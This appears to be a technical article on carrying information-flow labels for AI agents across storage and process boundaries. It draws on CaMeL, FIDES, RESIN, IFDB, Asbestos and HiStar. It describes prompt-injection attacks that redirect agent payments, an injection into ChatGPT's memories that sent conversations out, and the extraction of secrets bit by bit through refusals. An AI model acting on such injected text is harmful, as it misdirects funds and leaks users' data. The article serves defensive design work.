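# Carrying capability and provenance labels across serialization and process boundaries

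## Trust labels and what is lost when a value leaves the interpreter

Information-flow control is a computer security technique in which a system labels each piece of data and checks the label before letting the data go anywhere. The label records how secret the data is (its confidentiality), how much trust its sources deserve (its integrity), or both. Since 2025, several research groups have applied the technique to AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to read a user's request and carry it out by calling software tools, such as an email client or a database.

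In many of these systems, the labels exist only in the memory of the interpreter, the program that runs the agent's steps. When the agent saves a value to a file or a database, ordinary software writes out the value without its label. A program that later reads the value gets no record of where it came from or who may see it.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Researchers brought labels to agents mainly to stop prompt injection, in which a language model takes text in its data as an instruction. For example, a supplier's email might contain a line under the invoice telling the agent to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of tokens (fragments of words). *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with the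 older SQL injection attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can fix SQL injection because a database engine can keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token, so David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully fixed. The post describes models as "inherently confusable" deputies and calls for deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

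A confused deputy is a program that is led into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had a licence to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The code that wrote the output had been correct until somebody granted the licence. After that, the compiler had authority from both the user and the licence, and it had no way to state which one it was using for which file.

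Hardy's remedy was the object capability, or permission, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. A user who holds no permission for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler. This stops many such attacks but not all. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally defined the problem and proved that permissions rule it out only under restrictions that would make a language nearly useless. Tracking provenance, the record of which sources and steps produced a value, rules it out with fewer restrictions. An agent that pays invoices has the same weakness. It properly holds a permission to use the bank's payment service, so an attacker who can influence the account number it fills in can redirect a payment without holding any permission.

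### The planner, the quarantined model and the interpreter

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the agent between two models. A privileged model, the planner, receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into variables that the planner can refer to by name without access to their contents, so an injected instruction reaches only the model without tools.

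An attacker can still change the contents of the variables. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in the pattern. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model extracts Bob's address from some meeting notes. An attacker who can plant text in the notes can make the model return their own address instead. The agent still follows its plan, but it sends the document to the attacker.

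CaMeL, a 2025 system from DeepMind, closes this gap with a custom interpreter. The planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, and the interpreter runs it. Untrusted data can affect which planned branch runs, but it cannot add a new one, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains. Each variable also carries what CaMeL calls capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes their two parts: *Sources*, where the value came from, and *Readers*, who may read it. "Capability label" is a clearer name, because these capabilities only describe data and, unlike Hardy's, don't authorise their holder to do anything.

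A plan for recording a supplier's bank details could look like this:

```
email   = get_email("invoice from Acme Supplies")
account = query_quarantined_llm("Find the account number in [email]")
save_vendor("Acme Supplies", account)
```

The email comes from outside the company, so its label marks it as untrusted. The interpreter tracks that `account` derives from `email` and applies the same restrictions to `account`. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that takes the call, its arguments and their capability labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". For an email tool, the policy might require a trusted recipient and otherwise ask the user.

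Microsoft's FIDES, introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), works on the same principle and relies on two policies. The first allows a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. The second allows data out through a channel only if everyone at the other end is permitted to read it. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted injections. However, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences of this type cause a loss of up to 30% in completed tasks on that benchmark.

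A label can be wrong before it leaves the interpreter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a CaMeL program in which a public variable starts as true and is set to false only if a branch that depends on a secret runs. When the branch does not run, the interpreter leaves the variable's label unchanged, so the variable stays public even though its value now reveals the secret. FIDES deliberately does not track such indirect flows, because blocking them would forbid too much. Serializing a label correctly therefore also preserves any mistake the interpreter made in computing it.

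### Comparing and joining labels

A policy check compares labels using the relation ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂, read "ℓ₁ may flow to ℓ₂", which means that ℓ₂ restricts a value at least as much as ℓ₁ does. In the simplest case, public ⊑ secret and trusted ⊑ untrusted. Untrusted ranks above trusted because a program may safely do fewer things with untrusted data.

Instead of "public" and "secret", a label can hold the set of people allowed to read the value. A smaller set is then the stricter one. For a label made of an integrity level *i* and a reader set *R*:

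(i₁, R₁) ⊑ (i₂, R₂) exactly when i₁ ⊑ i₂ and R₂ ⊆ R₁

Some labels are incomparable, which means data may not flow between them in either direction. For example, trusted secrets may not flow to a public, untrusted place, and untrusted public data may not flow to a place reserved for trusted secrets.

When a program makes one value out of several, the result takes their join, written ⊔. This is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as each input: at least as secret as any of them, and no more trusted. With reader sets the join is an intersection:

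(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Suppose the account number is untrusted and readable by Alice and Bob, and a payment limit from a contract is trusted and readable by Bob and Carol. A payment instruction made from both is untrusted and readable only by Bob.

In ordinary code, the interpreter can see which variables enter an expression. In a language model, any word of the input may have shaped any word of the output, and the interpreter cannot see which ones did. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a security monitor for agents, calls tracking individual values through a model's inference an open problem. Values also lose their labels when they enter the conversation as text, as *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out in a comparison with CaMeL. The usual approach is to keep one label for the whole conversation, the join of the labels on everything sent to the model,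 and apply it to all output. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive method, which identifies the messages that influenced a reply and regenerates the reply from those alone.

Joining the labels of everything in the conversation is sound but imprecise. One outside email makes every later output untrusted. This is an example of label creep, in which labels grow more restrictive as data mixes, until they block useful actions. CaMeL avoids it by never showing untrusted data to the planner. FIDES moves a tool result into a variable only when the result's label is not allowed to flow to the conversation's current label. It can also record that an answer is only a yes or no, so that a policy may accept the answer because one bit gives an attacker little control. That exception does not cover an account number, which is a string.

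### An account number goes into a table

Acme Supplies emails its new account number to a company where Alice and Bob handle invoices. An agent runs the plan shown earlier. In the interpreter's memory the result looks roughly like this:

```
account = Labelled(
    value   = "TEST-0000-4417",
    sources = {"email from billing@acme.example"},   # untrusted
    readers = {"Alice", "Bob"}
)
```

The agent now makes a call to save it to the vendor table. Only Alice and Bob can access the table, so the write discloses nothing to anyone else. Recording what a supplier wrote does no harm as long as the record stays marked as untrusted, so the write policy accepts untrusted values and the call goes ahead.

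The tool behind it is ordinary database code, which expects a string. Python's standard JSON library raises an error when it meets an object of an unfamiliar class, and the natural fix is to pass `account.value`. As JSON, the row becomes:

```
{"vendor": "Acme Supplies", "account": "TEST-0000-4417"}
```

As CSV:

```
vendor,account
Acme Supplies,TEST-0000-4417
```

The value has left one program as bytes and will enter another. When the interpreter shuts down, its labels are lost. According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES also erases its labels at the end of each run.

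The next morning a payment program reads the row. If the program is label-unaware, meaning that it reads and writes values without reading or keeping their labels, it pays. If it runs in its own label-tracking interpreter, the interpreter has to give the string some label, and the obvious basis is the string's source, which is now the company's own vendor table. Costa and colleagues, in their assumptions about attackers, give search results from a corporate database as an example of confidential and *trusted* data. That is sensible for a table that only staff fill in, but here it gives text from a stranger's email the same trust as an entry typed by an accountant. A policy that requires a trusted account number for every payment works as designed and approves the transfer.

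Attackers have exploited storage in this way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS, in which an injection in a document or web page planted instructions in the app's "Memories" feature. The app presumably treated its memories as the user's own preferences. It kept sending the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by including them in the address of an invisible image.

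### The round-trip condition

The requirement that the vendor table broke is short. If a value goes out with label ℓ and returns with label ℓ′, then

ℓ ⊑ ℓ′

must hold. The label may come back stricter than it left, and never looser.

Kolluri and colleagues write a policy as a ceiling π for each argument of a tool, and the call passes when the argument's label may flow to π. If ℓ ⊑ ℓ′ holds and the payment program's check finds ℓ′ ⊑ π, then ℓ ⊑ π follows, so the original label would have passed too. If ℓ ⊑ ℓ′ fails, a tool whose ceiling is exactly ℓ′ will accept the returned value although it would have refused the original. For policies of this form, the condition ℓ ⊑ ℓ′ is therefore both necessary and sufficient for safety. If a program has combined several stored values along the way, the join of all their labels replaces ℓ.

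For the account number, ℓ is (untrusted, {Alice, Bob}). The table below assumes that a payment needs a trusted account number and that every recipient of an email must be allowed to read its contents.

| Label on return | ℓ ⊑ ℓ′? | What the payment program may do |
|---|---|---|
| trusted, everyone | no, for integrity and readers | pay the account; email the number to anyone |
| trusted, {Alice, Bob, Carol} | no, for integrity and readers | pay the account; email the number to Carol |
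| trusted, {Alice, Bob} | no, for integrity | pay the account |
| untrusted, {Alice, Bob} | yes | email the number to Alice or Bob for checking |
| untrusted, nobody | yes | hold the row |

People sometimes need to lower labels. Bob may phone Acme on a known number, confirm the new account and mark it as trusted. Deliberately treating a value as more trusted is called endorsement, and its counterpart for secrecy is declassification. Kolluri and colleagues built endorsement into their agent, Prudentia. In their example, a harmless email contains ten tasks, and the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. They left out declassification because whether to release private information depends too much on the situation. In both endorsement and declassification, a person decides to change the label and the system can record the decision, whereas in the vendor table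 the same change happened as a by-product of saving a string.

### The safe default and what it blocks

A bare string that reaches the payment program does not carry its label ℓ. The top of the order is the only default that satisfies the condition whatever ℓ was, because every label may flow to it. This top label is "untrusted and secret", or (untrusted, nobody) with reader sets.

By contrast, the language of Garby and colleagues treats an unlabelled value as trusted and public, which saves programmers from labelling every constant. This works because the value originates inside the interpreter, in a program whose text it has access to. The same rule is the worst one available for bytes arriving from a shared table.

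The safe default makes little difference to the Acme row, whose correct label would also have stopped the payment. The default does more harm to other rows. A supplier whose details an accountant typed in and verified years ago also has a bare string in the table, so the payment program must refuse that supplier too. It cannot email the row to Alice for checking, because the default label permits no readers. A forecast of next month's payments draws on every row, so it takes the strictest label among them. Strict checking prevents some tasks from being completed even when no labels are missing. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completes. If the checks stop a company's payment run every morning, the company will probably turn them off.

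*APPA* (2026) relaxes the rule by applying it later. Unlabelled data may pass through intermediate computation while the system keeps a list of unresolved sources. The system tries to establish a label only when a policy check needs one, and it does so within limits declared beforehand, so that an unreliable classifier cannot approve data too freely. If it cannot establish the label, the check fails. The forecast could then run on unlabelled rows, and the refusal would come only at payment or release. But something must still supply the label for the verified suppliers.

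### Five conditions for a safe crossing

The alternative to guessing is to send the label with the value. Adding a `label` column to the vendor table is a start, but the round trip can still fail at five points between the interpreter that computes ℓ and the check that uses ℓ′.

*Every output carries a label.* Suppose the vendor table has its new column, but a nightly job also exports the vendors to a CSV file without it, and the payment program reads the file. Backups, logs and error messages are outputs too, and so is the fact that a policy blocked something. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop that nobody tracks. An attacker who can make the loop repeat learns one bit from each refusal and can eventually extract a whole secret. *Kairos* labels stored outputs coarsely, by giving any location the agent writes to the merged labels of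 everything the agent read beforehand. When a structured record becomes text, Garby and colleagues preserve every restriction by joining all the labels nested inside the record, stripping them out, and putting the joined label on the whole. Acme's publicly known name then becomes untrusted and readable by only two people, because it shares a row with the account number.

*The label has to belong to that value*, because a reader can fall back on the safe default when a label is missing but not when it is wrong. Suppose the row holds Acme's old account number, labelled "trusted" because Bob verified it by phone. The email with the attacker's new number arrives, and an update overwrites only the account column, which leaves the new number labelled "trusted". *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) gives a similar case, in which an agent files a social security number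 as a date of birth and the system therefore checks the wrong permission. The paper's remedy is a private database that stores each item with its name, uses the name as the label, and adds new items only after the user has confirmed them.

*The label must be unforgeable.* Even an accurate pairing of value and label is unreliable if anyone with write access can change both. If suppliers can upload their details as a spreadsheet, Acme's impostor can include a label column and fill in "trusted". This could not happen inside the interpreter, because program text and email text cannot access the labels there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts labels, and the machinery that propagates and enforces them, as part of the trusted computing base, the components that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. A label in a table column is an ordinary string outside that base, so it needs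 its own protection, such as a signature or a store that only trusted code can write to.

The program that writes a label and the program that reads it must also interpret it the same way. Suppose the label column for Acme holds `["Alice", "Bob"]`. In FIDES, such a set can list the permitted readers of a value, in which case a join intersects it with other sets. It can also list the people who may have written the value, in which case a join takes the union. A payment program that mistakes one for the other will compute wrong labels from then on without raising an error. Scales also differ. Nikolaou and colleagues rank sources as trusted, user, untrusted and quarantined-model output, in that order, so "untrusted" is not their strictest level. APPA orders labels in the opposite direction, with the more restrictive ones lower, so a program that takes the higher of two APPA labels as a precaution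 picks the looser one.

Finally, *the reader must be unable to ignore the label*. Even if the Acme row carries a correct, signed label that every program in the company can interpret, the payment program may still run `SELECT vendor, account FROM vendors` and pay. A program that generally respects labels can also lose one on input, by treating an incoming string as its user's instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues used this to defeat a group of agents that were each secure alone. The crossing needs a reference monitor, a component that every access passes through and that enforces the label rules. For the vendor table, it could stand in front of the database or the bank's payment service, but it cannot be a library that the payment program can run without calling.

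## Saving labels with files and database rows

The vendor row lost its label because the database code stored the account number but had no place for the label. Programmers could fix each such write by hand, but they would have to find every one. The alternative is to change the language runtime, the software that executes a program, so that each write also stores the label and each read restores it. *Improving Application Security with Data Flow Assertions* (Yip, Wang and colleagues, 2009) describes RESIN, a modified runtime for PHP and Python that does this. RESIN targeted ordinary web flaws, but an agent's interpreter could store its labels in the same way.

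### Policy objects and filters

In RESIN, a programmer labels a value by attaching a *policy object* to it. The object holds data, such as an email address, and usually a method called `export_check`, which raises an error if the value is about to go somewhere it shouldn't. The rule is therefore part of the label, whereas CaMeL keeps its rules in separate functions for each tool.

Yip and colleagues illustrate the design with a flaw in HotCRP, a program for managing conference papers. HotCRP could email users a reminder of their password, and its preview mode showed emails in the browser instead of sending them. An attacker who requested someone else's reminder in preview mode would see that person's password. Under RESIN, the password's policy object holds the owner's email address, and its `export_check` allows the password only in an email to that address or a web page for the programme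 chair.

A *filter object* on each channel into or out of the runtime triggers the check. RESIN supplies default filters for files, sockets, web output, email and SQL queries. Each filter holds facts about its channel, such as an email's recipient, and passes them to the `export_check` of any labelled data leaving through it. Data moves freely inside the program, and the runtime copies the policy object along with it.

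Each character in a string carries its own policies. If a program joins "foo", under policy p₁, to "bar", under p₂, the first three characters of "foobar" keep p₁ and the last three keep p₂. In the reminder email, only the password's characters are restricted.

Adding two numbers leaves no such boundary, so RESIN by default attaches the policies of both numbers to the sum. For restrictions this works as a join, because the sum has to pass both policies' checks. For a mark of trust this default is wrong, because one input marked "authentic" would make the whole sum authentic. RESIN lets a policy class override the merge so that the sum keeps the mark only if every input had it, but the programmer has to remember to write the override.

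### Writing the label out and reading it back

When the application writes labelled data to a file, the file's filter serializes the policy objects into *extended attributes*, which are named metadata that many file systems store with a file's contents. The attributes record which bytes each policy covers. When the application reads the file, the filter rebuilds the objects and attaches them to the same bytes.

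For a database, the filter rewrites the SQL. It adds a policy column for each data column to every `CREATE TABLE` query. Suppose the tool that saves Acme's account number ran under RESIN, and the number carried a policy object of a class called `SupplierData`. The tool would issue an ordinary query:

```
INSERT INTO vendors (vendor, account)
VALUES ('Acme Supplies', 'TEST-0000-4417')
```

The filter would send the database something like this:

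```
INSERT INTO vendors (vendor, vendor_policy, account, account_policy)
VALUES ('Acme Supplies', NULL, 'TEST-0000-4417',
        'SupplierData; source=billing@acme.example; readers=Alice,Bob')
```

When a program under RESIN later selects `account`, the filter also fetches `account_policy`, rebuilds the policy object and attaches it to the string. The tool needs no code to save or restore labels. An update that replaces the account number also replaces its policy, so the new number cannot inherit the old one's "trusted" mark. If an attacker uses SQL injection to make the application select every password, the strings still carry their policies, and the filter on web output blocks them.

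RESIN stores only a policy's class name and data fields, and leaves the policy's code in the application. Tightening or loosening `export_check` therefore changes the rule for all the data already in storage. Two programs with different code for `SupplierData` will enforce different rules on the same row. If the fields change, someone has to convert the stored policies.

RESIN's default filters let through data that has no policy. This is unsafe, because a value that has lost its label comes back unrestricted. Yip and colleagues reverse this default to stop attackers from uploading a program to a website and getting the server to run it. The installer attaches a `CodeApproval` policy to the site's own code, and the interpreter's filter rejects any code without it. If a legitimate file loses its attributes, the site stops working, but the loss doesn't let an attacker's code run. The payment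 program could likewise require a "verified" mark on every account number. Protecting secrets this way would take more work, because programmers would have to mark every harmless piece of text that a program sends out.

### Flaws stopped and time spent

Yip and colleagues wrote checks of 6 to 32 lines each for applications that included HotCRP, the MoinMoin wiki, the phpBB forum and MIT's graduate admissions system. The checks stopped 22 flaws. Fourteen were already known, so the team may have shaped the checks to fit them. The eight that the team found afterwards are better evidence that the checks work. They included three SQL injection flaws in the admissions system and three missing access checks in phpBB plugins by outside programmers.

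Some of these successes depended on stored labels. One login library stored passwords in a plain text file that anyone could download from a web directory. The team changed 49 lines of the Apache web server's PHP module so that the server checks a file's stored policies before sending it. That server is the paper's only example of a second program that enforces the labels.

RESIN also depends on the application's code being trustworthy and, like FIDES, does not track indirect flows, but it requires little work from programmers. Adding read checks to the MoinMoin wiki took eight lines of code, while adapting the wiki to Flume took about 2,000. Flume enforces labels through the operating system and also protects against malicious server code.

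Generating a HotCRP page took 88 milliseconds instead of 66, an increase of 33%. SQL queries took four to eight times as long, and the slowdown for file operations varied widely. The times below are in microseconds, and each SQL query reads or writes ten cells.

| Operation | Ordinary PHP | RESIN, unlabelled data | RESIN, labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file | 5.6 | 7.05 | 18.2 |
| Read 1 KB from a file | 14.0 | 16.6 | 26.7 |
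| Write 1 KB to a file | 57.4 | 60.5 | 71.7 |
| SQL `SELECT` | 134 | 674 | 832 |
| SQL `INSERT` | 64.8 | 294 | 508 |

Most of the SQL overhead comes from parsing and rewriting each query, which the prototype did largely in PHP. An extra 0.7 milliseconds per query would be negligible for an agent that waits seconds for each reply from a language model.

### Row labels enforced by the database

Policy columns protect a table only if every program accesses it through a filter. A check inside the database engine also covers programs written without labels in mind. Schultz and Liskov (2013), in *IFDB*, built such an engine by modifying PostgreSQL. Their model, Query by Label, lets an application set limits on the confidentiality and integrity of the data it obtains (Schultz, 2012, *Decentralized information flow control for databases*).

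In systems of this kind, each running process also has a label. *Decentralized Information Flow Control with the LIO library* (Buiras, Levy and colleagues, 2013) gives the usual rules for files. A process may read a file only if the file's label may flow to the process's label. Writing to an existing file moves information in both directions, so it requires the two labels to be equal.

Under these rules, a database query returns only rows whose labels may flow to the process's label, and a new row takes the label of the process that inserts it. An agent that has read Acme's email runs as (untrusted, {Alice, Bob}), so the row it inserts for Acme gets that label. When a payment program running as (trusted, {Alice, Bob}) queries all vendors, the results omit Acme, so the program cannot pay the attacker even though its own code performs no checks. The agent also cannot overwrite a verified row,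 because the agent's label differs from the row's.

If a value with label ℓ goes into a row labelled ℓᵣ, the write rule guarantees ℓ ⊑ ℓᵣ. A process with label ℓ′ can read the row only if ℓᵣ ⊑ ℓ′. The round-trip condition, ℓ ⊑ ℓ′, follows by transitivity.

PostgreSQL's standard row-level security can also hide rows from particular users, but it doesn't track what a process has read. A program with access to a secret row can therefore copy its contents into a public table.

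Schultz and Liskov ported two web applications to IFDB, which caught several security bugs in them. IFDB's throughput matched ordinary PostgreSQL's for a real web application and was about 1% lower on a database benchmark. These results suggest that most of RESIN's SQL overhead is avoidable, although they are for whole workloads and RESIN's are for single queries.

*LWeb* (Parker, Vazou and Hicks, 2019), a Haskell framework for web applications, raises a process's label to cover each row the process reads, instead of hiding rows from it. The payment program would then receive Acme's row, become untrusted, and fail when it tried to write somewhere trusted. It gets complete data, but it can get stuck halfway through a job.

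LWeb also avoids policy columns by computing labels from a rule in the table's definition. In a table of friendships, for example, the rule lets the two users named in a row read the date of their friendship and lets only an administrator change it. The names determine the label, so the columns that hold them need their own fixed protection.

Parker and colleagues used LWeb for a programming contest's website with about 40 database tables. This fixed existing authorisation bugs and made queries take 2% to 21% longer. Only 80 of the site's 11,500 lines of code remained in the trusted computing base, along with LWeb itself.

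### Leaks through constraints and totals

A database can reveal a hidden row without returning it. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's lecture slides *Multilevel Security (MLS)* (2021) give the example of a user without clearance who tries to add an employee called Ann. If a secret row about Ann exists and names must be unique, the database has to reject the new row, and the user can infer from the rejection that the secret one exists. According to a 1996 report by the US National Computer Security Center, enforcing a constraint across data at several secrecy levels creates a signalling channel in most cases.

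The classic remedy is polyinstantiation, which makes the label part of the key so that the table can keep both rows. If the vendor table already holds Acme's old account number, verified by Bob, and the agent adds the new one from the email, the payment program receives only the verified row. Alice, working at the untrusted level, receives both and can compare them. Without polyinstantiation, an attacker could also block trusted entries. If a stranger's email got "Birch Ltd" into the table first, an accountant's later entry for that supplier would fail.

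Schultz and Liskov designed IFDB to handle constraints and transactions without such channels. *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* (2015) credits them with finding one attack through constraints, but argues that their remedy requires a database with multilevel security and doesn't stop other attacks by someone who actively queries the database.

Even if every field in a table is hidden, `SELECT count(*)` still reveals the number of rows. LWeb protects this number with a label on each table. The label's confidentiality part controls who may query the table, and its integrity part controls who may add or delete rows. If an agent can insert suppliers from its email, the number of suppliers is untrusted, even if accountants carefully entered the other rows. Label checks are also easy to get wrong, and Parker and colleagues found two leaks in LWeb's original rules while writing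 a machine-checked proof for it.

### File, row, field or byte range

Suppose the vendor table has 100 rows, with columns `vendor`, `account` and `owed` (the amount due). Accountants typed every row except Acme's. In that row, the name comes from the user's request, and the account number and amount come from the email. The table below shows what happens when the payment program accepts only trusted fields.

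| A label covers | Labels stored | Fields marked untrusted | Suppliers it can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole file | 1 | 300 | 0 |
| a row | 100 | 3 | 99 |
| a field | 300 | 2 | 99 |
| a range of bytes | 300 or more | 2 | 99 |

A file label is only one label to store, but it lets one email stop the whole payment run. Row labels prevent nearly all of that damage. Field labels add 200 more labels and protect only one more value, Acme's name, but they also let people endorse fields separately. If Bob phones Acme and confirms the account number, he can endorse the number alone. With a row label, he would also have to endorse the amount, which nobody has checked.

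Labeling byte ranges helps when one field mixes sources. In the note "New account TEST-0000-4417, call to confirm", for example, only the 14-character account number comes from the email. Byte ranges help less with text that a language model wrote, because the interpreter usually gives the whole reply one label. If an agent's interpreter labels each variable, it makes sense to store one label per field, since each variable usually fills one field.

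None of these choices helps with the total of the `owed` column. The sum depends on all 100 amounts, so its label is the join of their labels, which is untrusted. A program can get a trusted total by adding only the 99 trusted rows, but that total leaves out what the company owes Acme. A database that hides rows would return this smaller total without warning. RESIN tracks data only inside the language runtime, so it can't label the result of `SUM`, which runs in the database. To get a properly labelled total, a program would have to fetch the amounts and add them in PHP.

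### Where the stored label gets lost

Extended attributes are easily lost when a file is copied or sent. On Linux, the plain `cp` command copies a file's contents without them. `cp -a` tries to keep them but reports no error if the destination cannot hold them, such as a USB stick formatted as FAT. Email attachments and Git repositories don't include extended attributes. Space can also run out. ext4, a common Linux file system, normally limits all of a file's attributes to one block of at most 4 KB, and a long file with many labelled byte ranges may need more.

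Policy columns are harder to lose because they are ordinary data, but a CSV export can still drop them. If an application running under RESIN writes the export, the filter moves the labels from the columns into the CSV file's attributes, where they last until someone emails the file. If an accountant uses the database's own tool and exports only the `vendor` and `account` columns, the labels stay in the table. Exporting every column includes the policies, but only as text that the next program may ignore and that anyone can edit unless a signature protects it.

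A full database backup keeps the policy columns, whereas a file archive made with `tar` omits extended attributes unless the operator asks for them. Restoring a backup also restores old labels. If Bob marked an account number as trusted in March and withdrew the mark in April after discovering fraud, restoring the March backup brings the mark back.

Changing the table's columns can also lose labels. If a script adds an `iban` column from the database console, it bypasses RESIN's filter, which would have created a policy column beside it. If the script then copies the old account numbers into `iban`, the copies have no labels.

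With RESIN's default filters, all these losses make data less restricted. If a reader refused unlabelled values, a missing label would block the payment, which is at least a visible failure. This precaution doesn't help when a program writes without going through the filter. If a maintenance script updates `account` directly but not `account_policy`, the new number is stored with the old number's label, and later readers can't detect the mismatch.

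Enforcing labels in the database engine blocks this route for programs that connect through SQL, provided the engine checks everything they can do. The *sepgsql* module adds label-based checks to current PostgreSQL but does not cover all actions, according to Crunchy Data's documentation. Anyone who can open the database's files on disk can also bypass the engine's checks, unless the operating system labels those files too.

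## Operating systems that label every process and file

A database engine can enforce row labels only on programs that connect to it. An operating system can enforce labels on more programs, because a program must go through the kernel for almost everything it does outside its own memory, such as opening a file, sending a message to another program or using the network. If the kernel labels every process and file and compares the labels at each such request, it can enforce them even on programs that weren't written to use labels.

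Military systems have labeled processes and files for decades, with an administrator assigning labels from a fixed list. The US military standard calls for at least 16 levels and 64 categories, according to Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues in *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System* (2005). *Decentralized* information-flow control removes the administrator. Any program can create a category of secrecy or trust for use in labels, and it then holds permission to lift that category by declassifying or endorsing data. It can share this permission with other programs, while the system enforces the category on all the rest. Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov devised the idea for programming languages, and the research systems Asbestos (2005), HiStar (2006) and Flume (2007) then applied it to operating systems.

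### Asbestos: labels that spread with messages

Programs on Asbestos communicate by sending messages, and even reading a file means sending a message to a file server. A label gives each category a level from 0 to 3, where a higher level means more secret or less trusted. Each process has two labels. Its *send label* records how contaminated it already is, and its *receive label* sets the most contamination it can accept. The kernel delivers a message from process P to process Q only if P's send label may flow to Q's receive label:

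P_S ⊑ Q_R

On delivery, the kernel raises Q's send label to include P's:

Q_S ← Q_S ⊔ P_S

Receiving a message contaminates the receiver. After a process receives a secret, it can send messages only to processes that can accept that secret, whatever code it runs.

By default, send labels have level 1 in every category and receive labels have level 2. Level 3 therefore suits secrets, because no process can receive data at that level until a program with the right to lift the category raises that process's receive label. Data at level 2 can go to any process except those with lower receive labels.

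Suppose a company creates a category x for text from outside emails. The agent that read Acme's email has x at level 2 in its send label, and the payment program has x at level 1 in its receive label, so the kernel drops any message from the agent to the payment program. If the agent sends the account number to a spreadsheet program with default labels, the message arrives, but it raises the spreadsheet program's own send label to level 2 for x. The kernel then drops messages from the spreadsheet program to the payment program too.

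A process with the right to lift x has a special level, ⋆, in its send label. Incoming messages do not change this level, so the process can receive contaminated data and pass it on as clean. If Bob's approval program has this right, it can forward Acme's number to the payment program after Bob has phoned to confirm it.

A program that holds such rights for several users could become a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story, which had no way to state which credentials it meant to use. Asbestos prevents this by letting a sender attach a *verification label* that states the credentials it means to use for that message. The kernel checks that the sender has them, and the file server checks that they are sufficient for the requested write.

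When Asbestos drops a message, it doesn't report an error to the sender, because the error would reveal information about the receiver's label. This makes programs harder to debug.

### One web server for thousands of users

Contamination is a problem for a server with many users, because a process that has handled private data from both Alice and Bob can no longer reply to either of them. Running a separate process for each user solves this but takes a lot of memory.

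Asbestos offers an alternative that uses fewer resources, the *event process*. The server loads its code and then calls the kernel to wait for messages. When a new user connects, the kernel creates an event process with its own labels and a view of the server's memory. The kernel copies only the memory pages that the event process changes. After replying, the event process discards temporary data and pauses. The user's next message goes to the same event process, and the kernel restores its labels and private pages before running it. An attacker who exploits a bug in an event process can reach only that user's data.

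Efstathopoulos and colleagues built a web server this way. Each idle session needed about 1.5 memory pages of 4 KB, including one page for the session's data. A session in the middle of a request needed about eight more. The request-handling code was untrusted, but the network, login and database components had to behave correctly.

Saving labels to disk was harder because Asbestos guarantees unique category numbers only until the machine restarts, so a saved number could later refer to a different category. The web server therefore stores a user ID with each database row, in a column that the untrusted code cannot access. When that code queries a table, a trusted database proxy looks up each row's owner and sends the row in a separate message, contaminated with the owner's category. The kernel drops the rows that the requesting process may not receive.

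After a restart, a trusted identity server creates new categories for each user who logs in and again distributes the rights to lift them. The stored user IDs and passwords are enough to rebuild both labels and rights. However, each row can have only one category. Acme's account number needs one for secrecy and another for trust, so it would lose one of them.

### HiStar: labels that stay with their objects

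When a message changes a process's label in Asbestos, other programs can sometimes detect the change and learn something from it. Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues avoid this in *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* by requiring a program to raise its own label before it reads restricted data. A second label, its *clearance*, limits how far the program can raise the first.

The HiStar kernel has only six types of object:

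- a *segment* is an array of bytes, like a file;
- an *address space* lists the segments that a program has in memory;
- a *thread* runs code;
- a *container* holds other objects, like a directory;
- a *device* connects to hardware such as a network card;
- a *gate* is an entry point into another program.

Untrusted library code builds files, processes and user accounts from these objects, so the kernel has to compare labels in only a few places.

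A later article with the same title, by Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues (2011), replaces the numbered levels with simpler sets of categories, an idea taken from Flume. A thread *owns* the categories that it has the right to lift, and the kernel ignores those categories when it checks that thread's actions. For all other categories, a thread with label L_T can use an object with label L_O under these rules:

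| Action | Condition |
|---|---|
| observe the object | L_O ⊑ L_T |
| modify the object | L_T ⊑ L_O and L_O ⊑ L_T |

These are the LIO library's rules for files, applied to every object in the system.

An object's label can itself reveal information, so HiStar protects it with the label of the container that holds the object. A thread that can read a directory can also read the labels of the files inside and work out how far it must raise its own label to open one.

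Zeldovich and colleagues tested the design with ClamAV, a virus scanner of more than 40,000 lines. A 110-line program called `wrap` creates a new category and starts the scanner with that category in its label. The scanner can read a user's files but cannot alter them, use the network or pass anything to the program that downloads virus updates. Because only `wrap` owns the category, no other program can show the scanner's results to the user. The user's privacy depends on those 110 lines and the kernel, even if an attacker controls the scanner.

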